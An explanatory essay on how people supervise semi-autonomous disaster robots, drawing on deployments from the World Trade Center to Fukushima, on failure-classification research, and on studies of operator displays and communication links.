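# What disaster robot deployments show about supervising semi-autonomous systems

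## Disaster robots, their supervisors and how failures are recorded

Disaster robots are ground vehicles, drones and marine vehicles that emergency workers send into places where people cannot go, or cannot go safely. Responders first used them in 2001, in the rubble of the World Trade Center in New York, and first used small drones in 2005, after Hurricane Katrina. A person nearly always steers the robot, or gives it a task and watches it work, while other people wait for the pictures. A machine is semi-autonomous when it does part of its task without commands and depends on a person for the rest. Wrecked surroundings, tired crews and little time make these machines harder to supervise in a disaster, so the record of these missions is evidence of how well people can supervise semi-autonomous machines in general.

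Much of that record comes from Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University and a trained responder, who has taken part in 30 robot deployments since 2001 with the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue. When her book *Disaster Robotics* appeared in 2014, only one urban search and rescue team in the United States owned a robot, according to Texas A&M Engineering's *Robin R. Murphy's Disaster Robotics available February 2014* (2014), and most of the robots at disasters were on loan. iRevolutions' *Rescue Robotics Introduction* (2015), a blogger's review of the book, puts the average delay before responders used a robot at 6.5 days. The delay was half a day when the agency in command already had a robot or a partner with one.

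Small consumer drones have since become standard in disaster response, but ground robots have not. A ground robot costs $50,000 to $150,000, while a drone can cost as little as $1,000. Murphy said in Robohub's *An expert on search and rescue robots explains the technologies used* (2021) that public safety agencies cannot afford ground robots.

### What the robots do and who works with them

Disaster robots are used mainly for search, mapping, inspection and manipulation. Murphy, Tadokoro and colleagues, in *Search and Rescue Robotics*, define search as a concentrated effort to find victims or hazards in a structure, cave or wilderness area, where speed and completeness both matter. Ground robots have gone more than 60 feet into rubble, while a camera on a pole reaches about 18 feet. As of mid-2021, however, no team had found a living person with a ground robot. The robots have been useful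 in a more modest way, by showing engineers how the slabs lie so they can decide which piece to pull without causing a second collapse.

For mapping, a drone takes overlapping photographs and software joins them into one image of the site, called an orthomosaic. After an apartment tower collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, searchers downloaded the newest drone map to their phones and tablets at the start of each shift and marked their finds on it (Texas A&M Engineering, *Texas A&M rescue robotics expert shares observations from Surfside*, 2021). Inspection means judging whether a structure is safe. A drone can see accurately above the third storey, which a specialist on the ground with binoculars cannot do. Manipulation is physical work such as opening a door or picking up an object.

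A drone squad often has three members. The pilot (called the operator for a ground robot) controls the machine, a visual observer watches the surrounding airspace, and a data manager collects the files, backs them up and puts them into a form others can use. The incident commander ranks above the squads, runs the whole response and may never see a drone.

Murphy, Manzini and Peres's *Analysis Of Human Errors In Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* describes how drone missions were organized in Florida after Hurricane Ian in 2022. Each morning the commander sent a list of requests to a task force leader, who turned them into missions and divided these among the squads. The squads flew, came back in the late afternoon and handed over their data, which the data managers processed for the commander's evening planning. A mission in this sense succeeds only if the right data arrive on time and in the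 right form, so a flawless flight that yields an unusable video is a failure.

### Levels of control

Suppose a man is missing after a flood and a squad has one drone to search two kilometres of river bank. Under teleoperation, the pilot steers the drone remotely with a controller's sticks while scanning the video. Under supervisory control, the pilot draws the search area on a tablet and the drone flies up and down it in parallel lanes, while the pilot watches and can step in. If the squad had several drones, it could use directed autonomy, in which the supervisor marks a sandbank to search first and the drones choose which one goes and by what route. A fully autonomous drone would plan the search, recognise the man and report his position with nobody watching.

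Real machines seldom fall at one point on this range. The drone in the example may fly its lanes automatically while a person does all the searching.

In practice, crews have mostly controlled disaster robots manually. Murphy (2019), in *A User-Centric Perspective on Robust Autonomy in Unstructured Environments*, told an audience of roboticists that the disaster robots on her slides "all were teleoperated" and that operators turn the autonomy off. She explains this partly by saying that unreliable or unpredictable automation does not help, and partly by what the robot is for. In *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies*, Murphy distinguishes remote presence from taskable agency. An engineer who wants to look around inside a collapsed building, and to decide where to look as she goes, wants remote presence. No improvement in autonomy would remove the need for her, because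 her looking is the mission. A mapping flight is closer to taskable agency, and crews do hand it to software, though a person remains on call in case of trouble.

The distinction is useful but probably not fixed. Software that could reliably recognise a victim would turn some searches from presence into errands.

### Situation awareness

The supervisor has to know what is going on, whatever the level of control. This knowledge is called situation awareness, and its usual definition, from the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next.

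In the flood search, the pilot perceives an orange patch in the video and a battery reading of 40 per cent. She understands that the patch is a life jacket with someone in it, and that the drone has a headwind on the way home. She foresees that the water will cover the sandbank within the hour and that the drone must turn back in six minutes. Each level depends on the one before it, and a supervisor can fail at any of them. She may miss the patch, or see it and take it for a tarpaulin, or recognise the man and misjudge how soon the water will reach him. She also needs all three levels for both the river bank and the drone, and can easily lose track of one while attending to the other.

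### How researchers classify failures

The usual scheme for sorting failures in disaster robotics goes back to a master's thesis that Murphy supervised. Carlson (2004), in *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, collected 44 failures of ground robots from 13 earlier studies and sorted them first by whether their origin was physical or human. Physical failures occur in the robot itself, such as a jammed gripper or a control system crash. Human failures are either mistakes or slips. A mistake is carrying out the wrong plan, such as flying a mission with an unsuitable technique. A slip is an error in carrying out the right plan, such as performing a step out of order.

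Failures are also classified by severity, independently of whether they are physical or human. A terminal failure ends the mission before it achieves its goal. A non-terminal failure delays or degrades the mission, but the crew still completes it. If the drone over the river loses a motor and sinks, and the squad has no spare, the failure is physical and terminal. If the pilot files the video under the wrong stretch of river and the data manager spends an hour sorting it out, the failure is human and non-terminal.

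Carlson found that ground robots ran for 6 to 20 hours between failures, depending on what counts as a failure, and that slips outnumbered mistakes. These figures describe robots of the early 2000s, mostly outside disasters. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) drew on ten studies. One came from a real emergency, at the World Trade Center, another followed 13 robots through two years of regular use, and the other eight were field tests.

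Mistakes and slips are hard for an observer to tell apart because the difference lies in what the person intended. During the 2018 eruption of Kilauea in Hawaii, a drone on an automatic imaging flight hovered instead of climbing to its working height. The pilot eventually discovered that an altitude limit from an earlier flight on the US mainland was still in the settings. Murphy plausibly attributes the episode to lack of sleep, but the drone would have hovered in the same way whether the pilot forgot to reset the limit or did not know that the software would keep it.

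For that reason Murphy and colleagues, who had only mission logs, did not try to separate the two. They first added two categories from another taxonomy, lapses (failures of memory or attention) and deliberate violations. Then they sorted the errors by activity, which an analyst can usually identify from a log. Procedure-based errors arise in following a protocol, such as the rules for naming files, and skill-based errors arise in configuring or controlling the drone.

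Thierauf and Scheutz make a more basic criticism in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*. They argue that failure analysis often traces a single chain of cause and effect, while real failures tend to have several connected conditions, and that Carlson and Murphy's scheme ignores what the robot itself could do about the problem. They studied dive reports from Sentry, a deep-sea robot that technicians cannot reach under water. Their criticism has less force where a crew can haul the robot back by its tether. Even with good reports, sorting failures requires judgement. Two AI models used to classify the Sentry narratives agreed fully on 264 of 387 classifications, and the researchers settled the remaining 123 by hand.

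### The count of 34 disasters

Murphy's most quoted finding depends on these categories. *Disaster Robotics* covers 34 incidents between 2001 and 2013. Murphy told the magazine Emergency Management that the available data contained 13 terminal failures, in which the robot failed and the crew aborted the mission, and that "in about 51 percent of the cases it was human error". She gave the same percentage in a 2021 interview with The Conversation, which Robohub republished, and elsewhere the figure appears as "over 50%".

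The 51 per cent figure does not match a total of 13 failures, since six would be 46 per cent and seven would be 54. The smallest total that gives 51 per cent after rounding is 35 failures, 18 of them human. Murphy may have calculated the percentage over a larger set that included non-terminal failures, but this is not clear from the interview.

If the base really is 13, the figure is very uncertain. Reclassifying one case would move the share by almost eight percentage points, and a standard 95 per cent confidence interval around seven in 13 runs from roughly 25 to 81 per cent. Even that interval assumes the cases are a random sample, which they are not. "About half" is a fair summary of what Murphy found, but not a reliable estimate for other robots or other disasters.

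The percentage is also a share of failures, not a measure of how often people err. Texas A&M Engineering, citing the book, reports that robots rarely failed. Calculating the risk on a given mission would require the number of missions or hours of use, which are not given with the percentage.

Murphy told Emergency Management that, looking back over the cases, she found that the human at fault was often the designer, who had not given the user an interface with the information needed for a better decision: "You can only see what you can see." If she is right, the first remedy is a better display, followed by further operator training. The interview doesn't break down the cases, so her remark is an expert's judgement and not a second count. Still, it means that the 51 per cent figure for "human error" should not be taken as the share of failures for which operators were to blame.

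### Limits of the record

More effort would only partly solve the problem of small numbers. Murphy (2024), in *Participant Observer Ethnography in Disaster Robotics*, points out that disasters are rare and unrepeatable, and that the life-saving phase lasts between three days and two weeks. The data belong to the agency in charge, which may not release them. iRevolutions quotes Murphy as calling reporting "ad hoc", with no guarantee that every deployment has been recorded. Even a good record can miss some failures, such as when a robot drives past a buried victim, nobody notices, and the search is logged as complete.

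Logs are also incomplete because crews keep them to run the operation. The Hurricane Ian logs include errors that spoiled or delayed the data, because data managers had to repair those, but they would not include a pilot's error in flight that did no harm to the pictures. Murphy and colleagues therefore treat their error count as a lower bound.

Asking the crews has not filled the gap. At Hurricane Ian, data managers questioned pilots who were waiting for their files to copy, and the pilots complained to the task force leader that the questions wasted their time. During the 2016 Louisiana floods, pilots had to complete a repetitive 15-page survey to use certain drones. Murphy recalls that by the second day they were asking her which answers would help the research and whether she could fill in the survey for them.

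That leaves observation by people who are themselves part of the response. Murphy took part in 15 of the 34 deployments in her book, and she puts the mission before note-taking. She argues that taking part is the only practical and ethical way to study a disaster, since an outside observer uses up food, fuel and shelter and may endanger the crew. Taking part also wins cooperation, as at Hurricane Michael in 2018, where a researcher who helped with tedious chores found more pilots willing to take an attention test. The drawback is that a small circle of people supplied robots, worked on the missions, devised the categories and did the counting. Nothing suggests that they counted unfairly, but readers have little independent material to check their work against.

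### Grades of evidence

Because there are so few deployments, researchers also rely on drills, competitions and experiments. A drill rehearses a response in realistic surroundings with nobody's life at stake. At Disaster City, a training ground in Texas, the US standards agency NIST put robots through standard tests of features such as mobility and radio links. Responders could then use the robots in practice scenarios that included partly collapsed structures. Competitions such as the RoboCup rescue league set many teams the same course, which makes their robots easier to compare but also rewards teams for designing robots to suit that course. In a controlled experiment, the researcher keeps the task the same and varies one thing, such as the display or the number of operators, and so can tell what caused any difference in the results. However, the participants are usually rested, whereas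 responders at a real disaster may be short of sleep.

Which source of evidence deserves most trust depends on the claim. Only a deployment can establish that a problem occurs in real emergencies, and one well-documented case is enough for that. Researchers need an experiment to show that a particular display or crew size causes the problem. Murphy doubts how much laboratory work and simulation can show at present, because researchers have too few observations from the field to know which features of a disaster they need to reproduce. iRevolutions accepts this but defends simulations and exercises as places where people can learn a new technology before lives depend on it. Both positions are reasonable, and they concern different uses. A drill can train a crew well even if it doesn't reliably predict how often that crew will fail in a flood.

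## Seeing a disaster through a robot's camera

An operator who sends a ground robot into rubble usually loses sight of it within seconds. She then relies on video, perhaps some sound, and whatever the person handling the tether can feel. She has to use these to understand a place that nobody has seen since it collapsed, while other rescuers wait beside her for an answer.

### From image to understanding

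An operator who sends a shoebox-sized robot into a hole first needs a camera image that shows something. The robot's headlights are the only light, grey dust hides most colours, and loose debris gets in front of the lens. *Trial by Fire* (Murphy, 2004) reports that at the World Trade Center, where paper filled most of the cavities, something covered the camera for an average of 18 per cent of each run.

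The operator then has to judge size and distance. A single camera gives no depth, so she has to compare what she sees with objects whose size she knows, and a collapse leaves few of those intact. It is especially hard to tell whether the robot will fit under a slab. One robot at the World Trade Center could project a grid of laser light onto the scene as a guide to distance, but the grid was hard to interpret. The camera's view is also narrow, and robots at the site often rolled over debris or jammed against an obstacle just outside the frame.

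The operator has to work out how the robot is tilted and where its camera points. A cavity in the rubble has no visible horizon, so a robot lying at an angle and a robot facing a sloping slab can send back much the same image. If the camera is turned to one side, she can't see where the robot is going when she drives it forward. Often the only sign that the robot is stuck is that the image doesn't change when she pushes the joystick.

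Locating the robot in the building is even harder. GPS signals do not reach into dense rubble, and counting the turns of the tracks is useless when the tracks slip. Crews at the World Trade Center estimated the robot's distance from the length of tether in the hole, but that length didn't indicate direction.

Finally, she has to recognise objects and people. From a few centimetres above the floor, the camera mostly shows the underside of a chair, and may show only the hand of a buried person. These judgements depend on one another. If she misjudges the scale, she may mistake a pipe for a beam and plan the wrong route around it.

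### The World Trade Center, September 2001

Crews put the first robots into the rubble of the World Trade Center within a day or so of the 11 September attacks. The towers had come almost straight down and left few cavities above street level, so anyone still alive was probably in the basements. Rescuers therefore wanted the robots to look for people and for gaps or looser rubble where crews could dig down faster. Many of the search cameras that rescuers pushed in on poles melted in the heat.

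Crews used three models on the pile during the rescue phase, which lasted until 21 September. The micro-Tracs and the micro-VGTV, both made by Inuktun, were tracked robots for inspecting ducts and pipes. Each weighed 4.5 kilograms, carried a colour camera and two-way audio, and drew power through a tether. The micro-VGTV could also change shape to raise its front end. The Solem, a 15-kilogram bomb-disposal robot, worked by radio and had a black-and-white camera. Operators steered all of them by hand. Larger robots stayed behind because they did not fit on the bus from the rescuers' camp, and the task forces turned down iRobot's Packbot because it was obviously still a prototype.

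Rescuers called the robots out eight times and used them on four of those calls, in eight voids. Runs into a void, called drops, lasted 6 minutes 44 seconds on average, and the longest took 24 minutes 40 seconds. On the night shift of 18 to 19 September, the team searched for 13 minutes out of 12 hours and spent most of the rest waiting. Murphy thinks the task forces could have used the robots more and didn't because none of them knew the technology, but the main obstacle was that the pile was seldom safe to enter. The robots found several sets of remains and no survivors.

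The recordings show that the operators struggled to see. They spent about a tenth of the Inuktun robots' running time adjusting the headlights, although they knew that the camera's automatic brightness correction cancelled the adjustment. They said they were trying anything to get a better view. For 8.9 per cent of an average run, the robot was perched on debris or in the wrong shape for the terrain. Collisions averaged 0.25 per drop. These figures come from very few drops (someone taped over the two runs of 12 September), and that collision rate would mean two collisions in eight drops.

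The most troubling error involved human remains inside a hollow steel beam in the rubble of Tower 2. The robot's camera showed a torso, a head and a hand, but numerous task force members watched the images repeatedly at the site and identified only the torso. Firefighters in Hillsborough County, Florida, noticed the head and the hand when they reviewed the tapes later. Murphy concludes that unaided human perception may not be good enough for this work, especially when people are exhausted. The firefighters in Florida were probably better rested, but they were also in no hurry, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of fatigue and time pressure. The camera was not at fault, because its images held enough detail for the firefighters to recognise the head and the hand, though both groups may have missed other things.

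Casper, who wrote a master's thesis on the human side of the response, published a fuller analysis with Murphy in 2003. Its 17 findings concern the effect of the surroundings, the skills that people and robots showed or lacked, the search task, relations among the rescuers, and what information they passed on and when. Its 11 recommendations include studies of how rescue groups organize themselves and of users' confidence in the robots, and more research on interfaces that assist perception. Casper and Murphy also asked for formal models of the robot's state, the state of the world, and what the team has already observed. The record of past observations matters because a searcher has to report how much of a void the camera covered, as well as what was in it.

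### The Miami drill

Two months later, at a training exercise in Miami, researchers were able to film the operators and the robot's view at the same time. Burke (2004), in *Moonlight in Miami*, studied three trainees and two instructors from the roughly 90 people who took part. The trainees had received a 20-minute introduction to rescue robots. During a 16-hour drill, much of it at night, teams searched a partly collapsed warehouse and nearby rubble piles. The five operators' runs with Inuktun robots produced 66 minutes of tape.

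Burke treated conversation as evidence of what the operators understood. She coded each statement by who spoke to whom, its grammatical form (question, instruction, comment or answer), its purpose and its topic. She counted talk about the robot's condition, its position, the surroundings, or how a new observation fitted earlier ones towards the first two levels of situation awareness, perceiving and understanding. She took talk about the route or the search plan as a sign of the third level, foreseeing what comes next, because planning a search well requires foresight.

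The robot stood still for 49 per cent of the time. About half of the operators' statements fell under the first two levels. Only 16 per cent of the statements described the surroundings or connected them with something the operator already knew. By subtraction, roughly a third were about the robot's condition and whereabouts, about twice as many as were about the place being searched. Operators also asked teammates for help making sense of the picture. Those with better awareness talked more about strategy and the robot's position, and gave more instructions.

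The robot may have stood still because the operator was trying to understand the image, but the similarity of the two percentages doesn't prove this. Burke had not yet matched statements with movements, and a robot may also stop because its tether has caught or because a beginner is looking for a button. The cameras could tilt but not pan, so the operator had to turn the whole robot just to look to the side.

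Five operators are enough to show that trained rescuers have this difficulty outside the extreme conditions of the World Trade Center, but too few to establish how common it is or which habits go with good awareness. If a researcher splits five people into a group of two and a group of three, the two will take the top two places on any given measure one time in ten by chance, and the coding scheme provides many such measures. It is also unclear whether talking improves awareness or whether people who understand the scene have more to say.

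### What helped at the competitions

Competitions offer more runs than real disasters, and researchers can film the robot from outside. At RoboCup 2003 in Padua, teams steered robots through mock disaster sites to find dummies. *Evaluation of Human-Robot Interaction Awareness in Search and Rescue* (Scholtz, Young and colleagues, 2004) analysed the 12 semifinal and final runs of the top three teams. The researchers looked for critical incidents, situations where the robot could damage itself, a victim or the surroundings, and counted only those that ended badly. They reported 52, though their counts by team add up to 53. Two coders working separately both noticed 71 per cent of them.

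| | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's view | Goggles that steered the cameras by head movement; one camera could show the wheels, another faced backwards | One movable camera, one fixed camera looking down on the robot | 360-degree camera, separate video, map, laser and sonar |
| Bumps and slips in tight spaces | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Robot stuck or hindered by an obstacle | 6 | 9 | 11 |
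| Robot tipped, wedged or damaged | 5 | 2 | 5 |

Team C's operator had the most information but also the most trouble. The other two operators could see part of the robot against its surroundings, which gave them a sense of scale and let them steer through very narrow gaps. Scholtz and colleagues therefore recommended a visible frame of reference, indicators of the robot's tilt and camera position, sensor readings combined in one view, a way to inspect the robot's body, and automatic switching to the rear camera in reverse. But Team B did best with the sparsest display, and its robot was also unusually good at getting over obstacles. With only three teams, each using a different robot, we can't tell how much of the difference in performance was due to the operator's view.

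The coders traced every incident to the operator's poor awareness of the robot or its surroundings, but their coding scheme left them little choice. Three of its five kinds of awareness did not apply to a single operator steering robots by hand, and the mission was too simple to misunderstand, which ruled out a fourth. The scheme also had no category for an operator who saw an obstacle but steered badly, or for a robot that could not climb it.

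In *Rescuing Interfaces*, Yanco and Drury compared 13 entries that reached the finals of another rescue competition, run by the American AI society AAAI, between 2002 and 2004. They scored each run by the number of victims found, minus penalties for bumps and damage. In 2002 one team drove for several minutes with its camera off-centre because the screen didn't show its angle, a mistake drone pilots have also made. The team then added an indicator, finished its mapping software and moved everything to one screen, and its average score rose from −1.8 to 2.2. Another team went from a text interface with 14 windows to a single window, nearly half of it video. Its score rose from 1.8 to 3.0, mostly because it hit fewer things. Both teams had also had more practice by then.

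From these cases Yanco and Drury recommend a large video image, no overlapping windows, and a single monitor. They also recommend using a second robot to look at one that is stuck, which one operator did successfully. The advice about monitors has the weakest support. All but one of the entries in first or second place used one monitor, but official rankings also depended on other factors, such as map quality. On Yanco and Drury's own score, the seven single-monitor entries average about 1.6 points and the other six about 1.4, a very small difference. The operators had built the systems themselves, so a firefighter would probably do worse with any of these displays.

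### Whether awareness is the bottleneck

*Up from the Rubble*, a 2005 paper by Murphy and Burke, draws on three deployments (the World Trade Center, Hurricane Charley and the La Conchita mudslide) and nine field exercises. Its central claim is that the major bottleneck is building situation awareness, not autonomous navigation. Murphy and Burke therefore treat the robot as a source of information for a team of experts, and they report that two operators working together were far more likely to find a victim than one. CRASAR's *Anniversary of 9/11 and human-robot interaction* (2012) similarly concludes that the robots of 2001 were physically good enough and that human-robot interaction had the most room for improvement.

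But on the night in 2001 when the team searched for 13 minutes, both robots broke down in the void and two people had to go back to the camp for a spare. Murphy also stressed the need for mechanically better robots. Murphy and Casper (2002) found in *Human-Robot Interactions in Robot-Assisted Urban Search and Rescue* that errors in controlling the robot were more common than errors in deciding where to use it, and suggested that software could take over many of the routine actions.

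Control errors do not necessarily count against the claim, since an operator who steers into a wall she cannot see has made a control error because she lacked awareness. But almost any bump can be explained this way, as the coding in Padua illustrates. A fairer test keeps the robot and the course the same and changes only what the operator can see. If driving improves, poor awareness contributed to the driving errors.

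### Newer displays

Zaman, ElSayed and colleagues (2026) came close to running that test in *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence*. Seventeen people in virtual reality headsets guided a four-legged robot through a foam-walled maze and photographed symbols on the way. In some runs they aimed the robot's upper camera with a joystick, and in others the camera followed their head movements, much as Team A's had in Padua. When people drove with a joystick, head control cut the average time from 258 to 178 seconds and the average number of wall contacts from 6.05 to 2.79 per run. When they drove by walking on a treadmill, head control still saved time but barely changed the number of contacts.

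So changing how people looked around improved their driving, as the bottleneck claim predicts. Part of the gain may have come simply from head control leaving the thumbs with less to do.

Maps may also help. In *An XR-Based System for Enhanced Spatial Awareness in Mobile Robot Teleoperation*, Priyadarshan, Pericu and colleagues (2026) had 20 people, most of them new to robots, drive a wheeled vehicle through an indoor obstacle course. With only front and rear cameras, they averaged 55.6 seconds and collided most often. A live floor map drawn from laser measurements cut the average to 46.1 seconds. Hand controllers that vibrated on the side of a nearby obstacle, starting at 85 centimetres and reaching full strength at 50, cut it to 42.8. However, each person drove the same course in all three modes, and practice can produce a gain of this size. In the maze experiment, where Zaman and colleagues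 balanced the order of the conditions, people were 18 per cent faster in the last block of runs than in the first, similar to the 17 per cent saved with the floor map.

Other designs show the operator the robot's posture, which she can't see through its camera. *Hector UI* (2025) describes an interface for rescue robots that draws the robot, with its joints in their current positions, inside a three-dimensional model of its surroundings. The operator can view this model from the front, back or either side, which once required a second robot. Each camera image also shows its frame rate and delay in the corner, so she can tell when the image is old.

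*Real-time Photorealistic Mapping for Situational Awareness in Robot Teleoperation* (2025) describes the ideal map as lifelike and available as soon as the operator starts work, but notes that visual accuracy takes computing power and causes delay. The delay may not matter in a long inspection, but it could make the map useless in a seven-minute drop. Rescuers at the World Trade Center walked away from robots several times before the crews learned to keep the robots switched on and deliver a first image within two minutes.

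None of these results helps explain why operators at the World Trade Center did not recognise the remains in the steel beam. The camera there was already pointing at the head and the hand. In the maze, people photographed about 99 per cent of the targets whichever way they controlled the camera, because the targets were marked symbols on plain walls. An experiment on the World Trade Center failure would need targets that people can look straight at without recognising, and operators who have been awake for most of the night.

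## Losing contact with the robot

An operator sees the robot's surroundings only through a communication link, usually radio or cable. She loses part of her view if the link weakens, and all of it, along with control of the robot, if the link breaks. The best-documented example is the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan, where crews began with radio in April 2011 and started training with cable within weeks. In October they lost a robot when its cable snagged, and they then used successors that had both radio and cable.

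### What the link carries

Video from the robot takes up nearly all the capacity of the link. Commands to the robot, such as a joystick position or an instruction to tilt a camera, need very little data, and status readings sent back, such as the battery level or the angle of the body, need little more. Quince, a tracked Japanese rescue robot adapted for Fukushima, had seven cameras and needed at least 30 megabits per second, according to its developer Koyanagi (小柳, 2012) in *災害対応ロボットの実用化と課題*. Nuclear Engineering International reports that one camera watched the cable winder and another pointed at the display of an ordinary digital dosimeter. An operator who lost video from the dosimeter camera also lost the radiation reading.

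The two directions of communication can fail separately. In September 2024, the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), was about to clip a fragment of melted fuel weighing less than 3 grams from inside unit 2 when the control room stopped receiving pictures from two of the four cameras on the extendable robot. TEPCO halted the attempt, ABC News reports in *A glitch halts again Telesco the robot's attempt to get a sample*.

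Walls can block radio almost completely. In April 2011 nobody had published data on radio inside a reactor building, so Koyanagi's team got permission to test it in a unit awaiting decommissioning at Hamaoka, another Japanese nuclear plant. They tried all of Quince's radios, along with equipment whose use is normally restricted, but contact held only while there was a clear line of sight between the two antennas. Koyanagi concluded that they would have had to install several hundred new antennas to drive a robot all over the building. Staff at such plants can use cordless phones indoors only because each building has 100 to 250 antennas. *Emergency response to the nuclear accident at the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Plants* (Nagatani, Kiribayashi and colleagues, 2012) draws the same conclusion from the same tests.

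Distance also weakens the signal, and manufacturers quote ranges for a clear view. METI's *運用実績の収集・アーカイブ化* (2013), a Japanese government record of the robots used at Fukushima, lists a range of more than 800 metres in line of sight for one robot and about 3 kilometres in ideal conditions for a remote-controlled loader. When the signal falls short, the operator has to move closer. At Fukushima that meant working near the damaged reactors, so a poor link exposed the crew to radiation as well as degrading the picture.

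When bandwidth is low, the operator gets fewer, coarser or jerkier pictures. She may have to give up the side and rear views, which best show whether the robot will clear an obstacle.

Delay makes the operator steer by an old picture. Suppose the video takes a quarter of a second to reach her and her command takes just as long to get back. At 1.2 metres per second, Quince's speed on flat ground, the robot travels 60 centimetres after an obstacle comes into view before it receives the command to stop, even if she reacts instantly. She can drive a little, stop, and wait for the picture to catch up. This works on a level floor, though slowly, but not when the robot has started to slide down a staircase.

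### Radio and cable

A radio-controlled robot can go through doors, turn round and come back another way. Its signal often gets worse before it disappears, which gives the operator a chance to back the robot up to the last place where the signal was good. Inside thick walls, though, the robot may lose contact as soon as it turns a corner.

A cable carries full video whatever walls are in the way, but the robot has to unreel it behind itself, avoid driving over it, and usually return by the same route. Koyanagi's team needed 500 metres of light, compact, tough cable that was available at short notice and had enough bandwidth for the cameras. They tried optical fibre, network cable and anything else that looked possible, then settled on a twisted pair of copper wires with VDSL, which also provides home broadband over telephone lines.

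Radio and cable differ most on the return trip. With radio, contact normally improves as the robot retraces its route. A robot on a cable has to take in the slack as it returns, past every corner and pipe the cable has touched. The crews at the World Trade Center could at least pull on the tether if a robot got stuck, but nobody can haul a robot down several flights of stairs by a communication cable.

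### PackBots in pairs

The American manufacturer iRobot donated two PackBots and two larger Warriors less than a week after the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011, and its engineers trained Japanese operators the following week. TEPCO did not use the robots for another three weeks. On 17 and 18 April, the PackBots became the first robots to enter the reactor buildings, according to *Deployment of Robotics to stabilize the accident at Fukushima Daiichi NPS* by TEPCO's Arahata (2016). The PackBots opened double doors and sent back video and radiation readings from the ground floors of units 1, 2 and 3. In unit 2, the link worked but steam fogged the camera, and the crew had to finish the survey another day.

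The crews normally sent PackBots in pairs so that one could support the other's radio contact, give a better view of the work, and help if the other got into trouble.

Most of the detail about this work comes from an operator who blogged under the initials S.H. until the blog disappeared in the summer of 2011. IEEE Spectrum's *Fukushima Robot Operator Writes Tell-All Blog* translated parts of a saved copy. iRobot confirmed that the machines in S.H.'s videos were the ones it had donated, but he is the only source for many of the incidents below.

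S.H. and his colleagues drove with a video-game controller while wearing a bulky mask and up to five pairs of gloves. The controller had separate modes for driving and for moving the arm. The operator had to keep switching between them on stairs, because a PackBot flips over unless the arm shifts its weight at the top and bottom of the climb. One PackBot had five cameras and the other four, but the screen showed only two views at a time. S.H. doesn't say whether the radio or the software set that limit. He found that the less powerful of the two types of radio unit reached further. He never got used to swapping these units while wearing three or four layers of gloves.

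By 9 May the radio link was no longer reliable enough for stairs, and S.H. was practising with optical fibre. The radio unit was replaced by a reel that held 300 metres of fibre and wound it in and out automatically. The robot had to climb backwards and then make a 180-degree turn on a small landing without running over the fibre. The crew rehearsed this in unit 5, which had suffered less damage.

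The crew still used radio on 3 June, when they surveyed the ground floor of unit 1 from a spot with fairly low radiation. On 15 June they tested cable and radio together. One PackBot pulled 45 metres of network cable and carried an antenna and a signal booster, which made it a radio base inside the building. The other could then continue without a cable down towards the flooded basement. The network cable had no reel, so an assistant had to feed it out and pull it in by hand.

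They used this arrangement at unit 3 on 23 June, with the operators in a 15-ton truck converted into a radiation shelter. The cable ran along the roadside to the first PackBot, and the crew had marked it with cones. The shelter's outside camera showed a 4-ton truck coming. The driver got out and began to remove the cones. S.H. and a TEPCO employee ran out to stop him, but he ignored them and drove over the cable two or three times. The link cut out two or three times, but the ground was soft with mud and ash, and the cable survived. S.H. wrote that if it had broken, both robots would have been lost in a high-radiation area.

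So the second robot protected the crew if one machine failed, but not if the cable that both machines needed failed. The threat also came from outside the robot team. The driver worked at the headquarters of S.H.'s own company, and headquarters staff did not attend the meetings where crews told each other what they were doing.

Relaying was still useful. For a clean-up of unit 3 on 1 July, the crew planned to have a PackBot pull the cable and boost the signal for a Warrior, which vacuumed about 100 square metres of floor with a nozzle fixed to its arm.

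### Quince

The Chiba Institute of Technology, Tohoku University and the International Rescue System Institute developed Quince. After the Hamaoka tests, they replaced radio with cable as its main link. They planned for a wired Quince to carry the signal into the building and a second Quince to go ahead of it under radio control, much as the PackBots did. But according to METI, the crews used the wired robot by itself.

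Quince left for Fukushima on 20 June 2011 and went on six missions. The first, an attempt to lower a water gauge into a basement, failed partly because nobody knew the exact width of the stairs. The robot later sampled dust on the upper floors of unit 2, and measured radiation and photographed equipment in units 2 and 3.

On 20 October the operator drove Quince up through unit 2, checked important equipment on the third floor, and continued to the fifth (top) floor to examine the area around the fuel pool. As Quince crossed the third floor on the way back, its cable caught on part of the building. The winder overloaded and the cable broke. Quince's software was designed to stop every motor within one second of losing contact, which kept the robot from running out of control but left it unable to return.

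Other accounts differ slightly. Asahi Shimbun's *Disaster relief robot Quince stuck in Fukushima reactor* (2011) reports that the robot got stuck first and lost contact later, while TEPCO said only that it had become inoperable. These versions are compatible if the snagged cable held the robot in place before breaking. The order matters because an operator who is still in contact with a stuck robot has some time to act, for instance by driving it back to free the cable. None of the accounts gives the length of any such interval.

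Although Quince did not come back, the mission still produced its main result, and TEPCO reported dose rates from 9 millisieverts per hour on the first floor to 40 on the third. The loss therefore doesn't fit neatly into the usual distinction between terminal and non-terminal failures.

In *Nuclearized Robotics*, Kawatsuma reports that more than 20 robots carried out dozens of operations during the emergency phase, which ended in December 2011, and that two did not return. One must be Quince, and the other is probably the T-Hawk, a small drone that made an emergency landing on the roof of unit 2 after engine trouble. Kawatsuma attributes no accidents to radiation, which many people had expected to be the main danger to the electronics.

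### The redesign and later cable failures

fuRo's *Quinceによる福島原発対応 Ver2*, a set of slides from Koyanagi's research centre in Chiba, lists what the developers changed. Quince 2 and Quince 3 had a fully automatic cable winder, a faster link, and a new screen with warnings. They also carried a radio as a backup, together with a rescue procedure for a robot whose cable had broken:

1. A second robot waits near the operator while the first one works.
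2. If the first robot loses its cable link, the operator drives the second one to within radio range of it.
3. The two robots connect by radio, and the operator controls both through the second robot's cable.
4. Software cuts both back to the functions they need to get home, because one cable now has to carry the data for two machines.

The procedure deals with the weakness the truck exposed in June, because the second robot brings its own cable. It also uses the Hamaoka finding that radio was useless from outside the building but could bridge the last few metres between two robots in sight of each other. However, the crew needs a spare robot, which has to drag its cable through the same building where the first one got caught.

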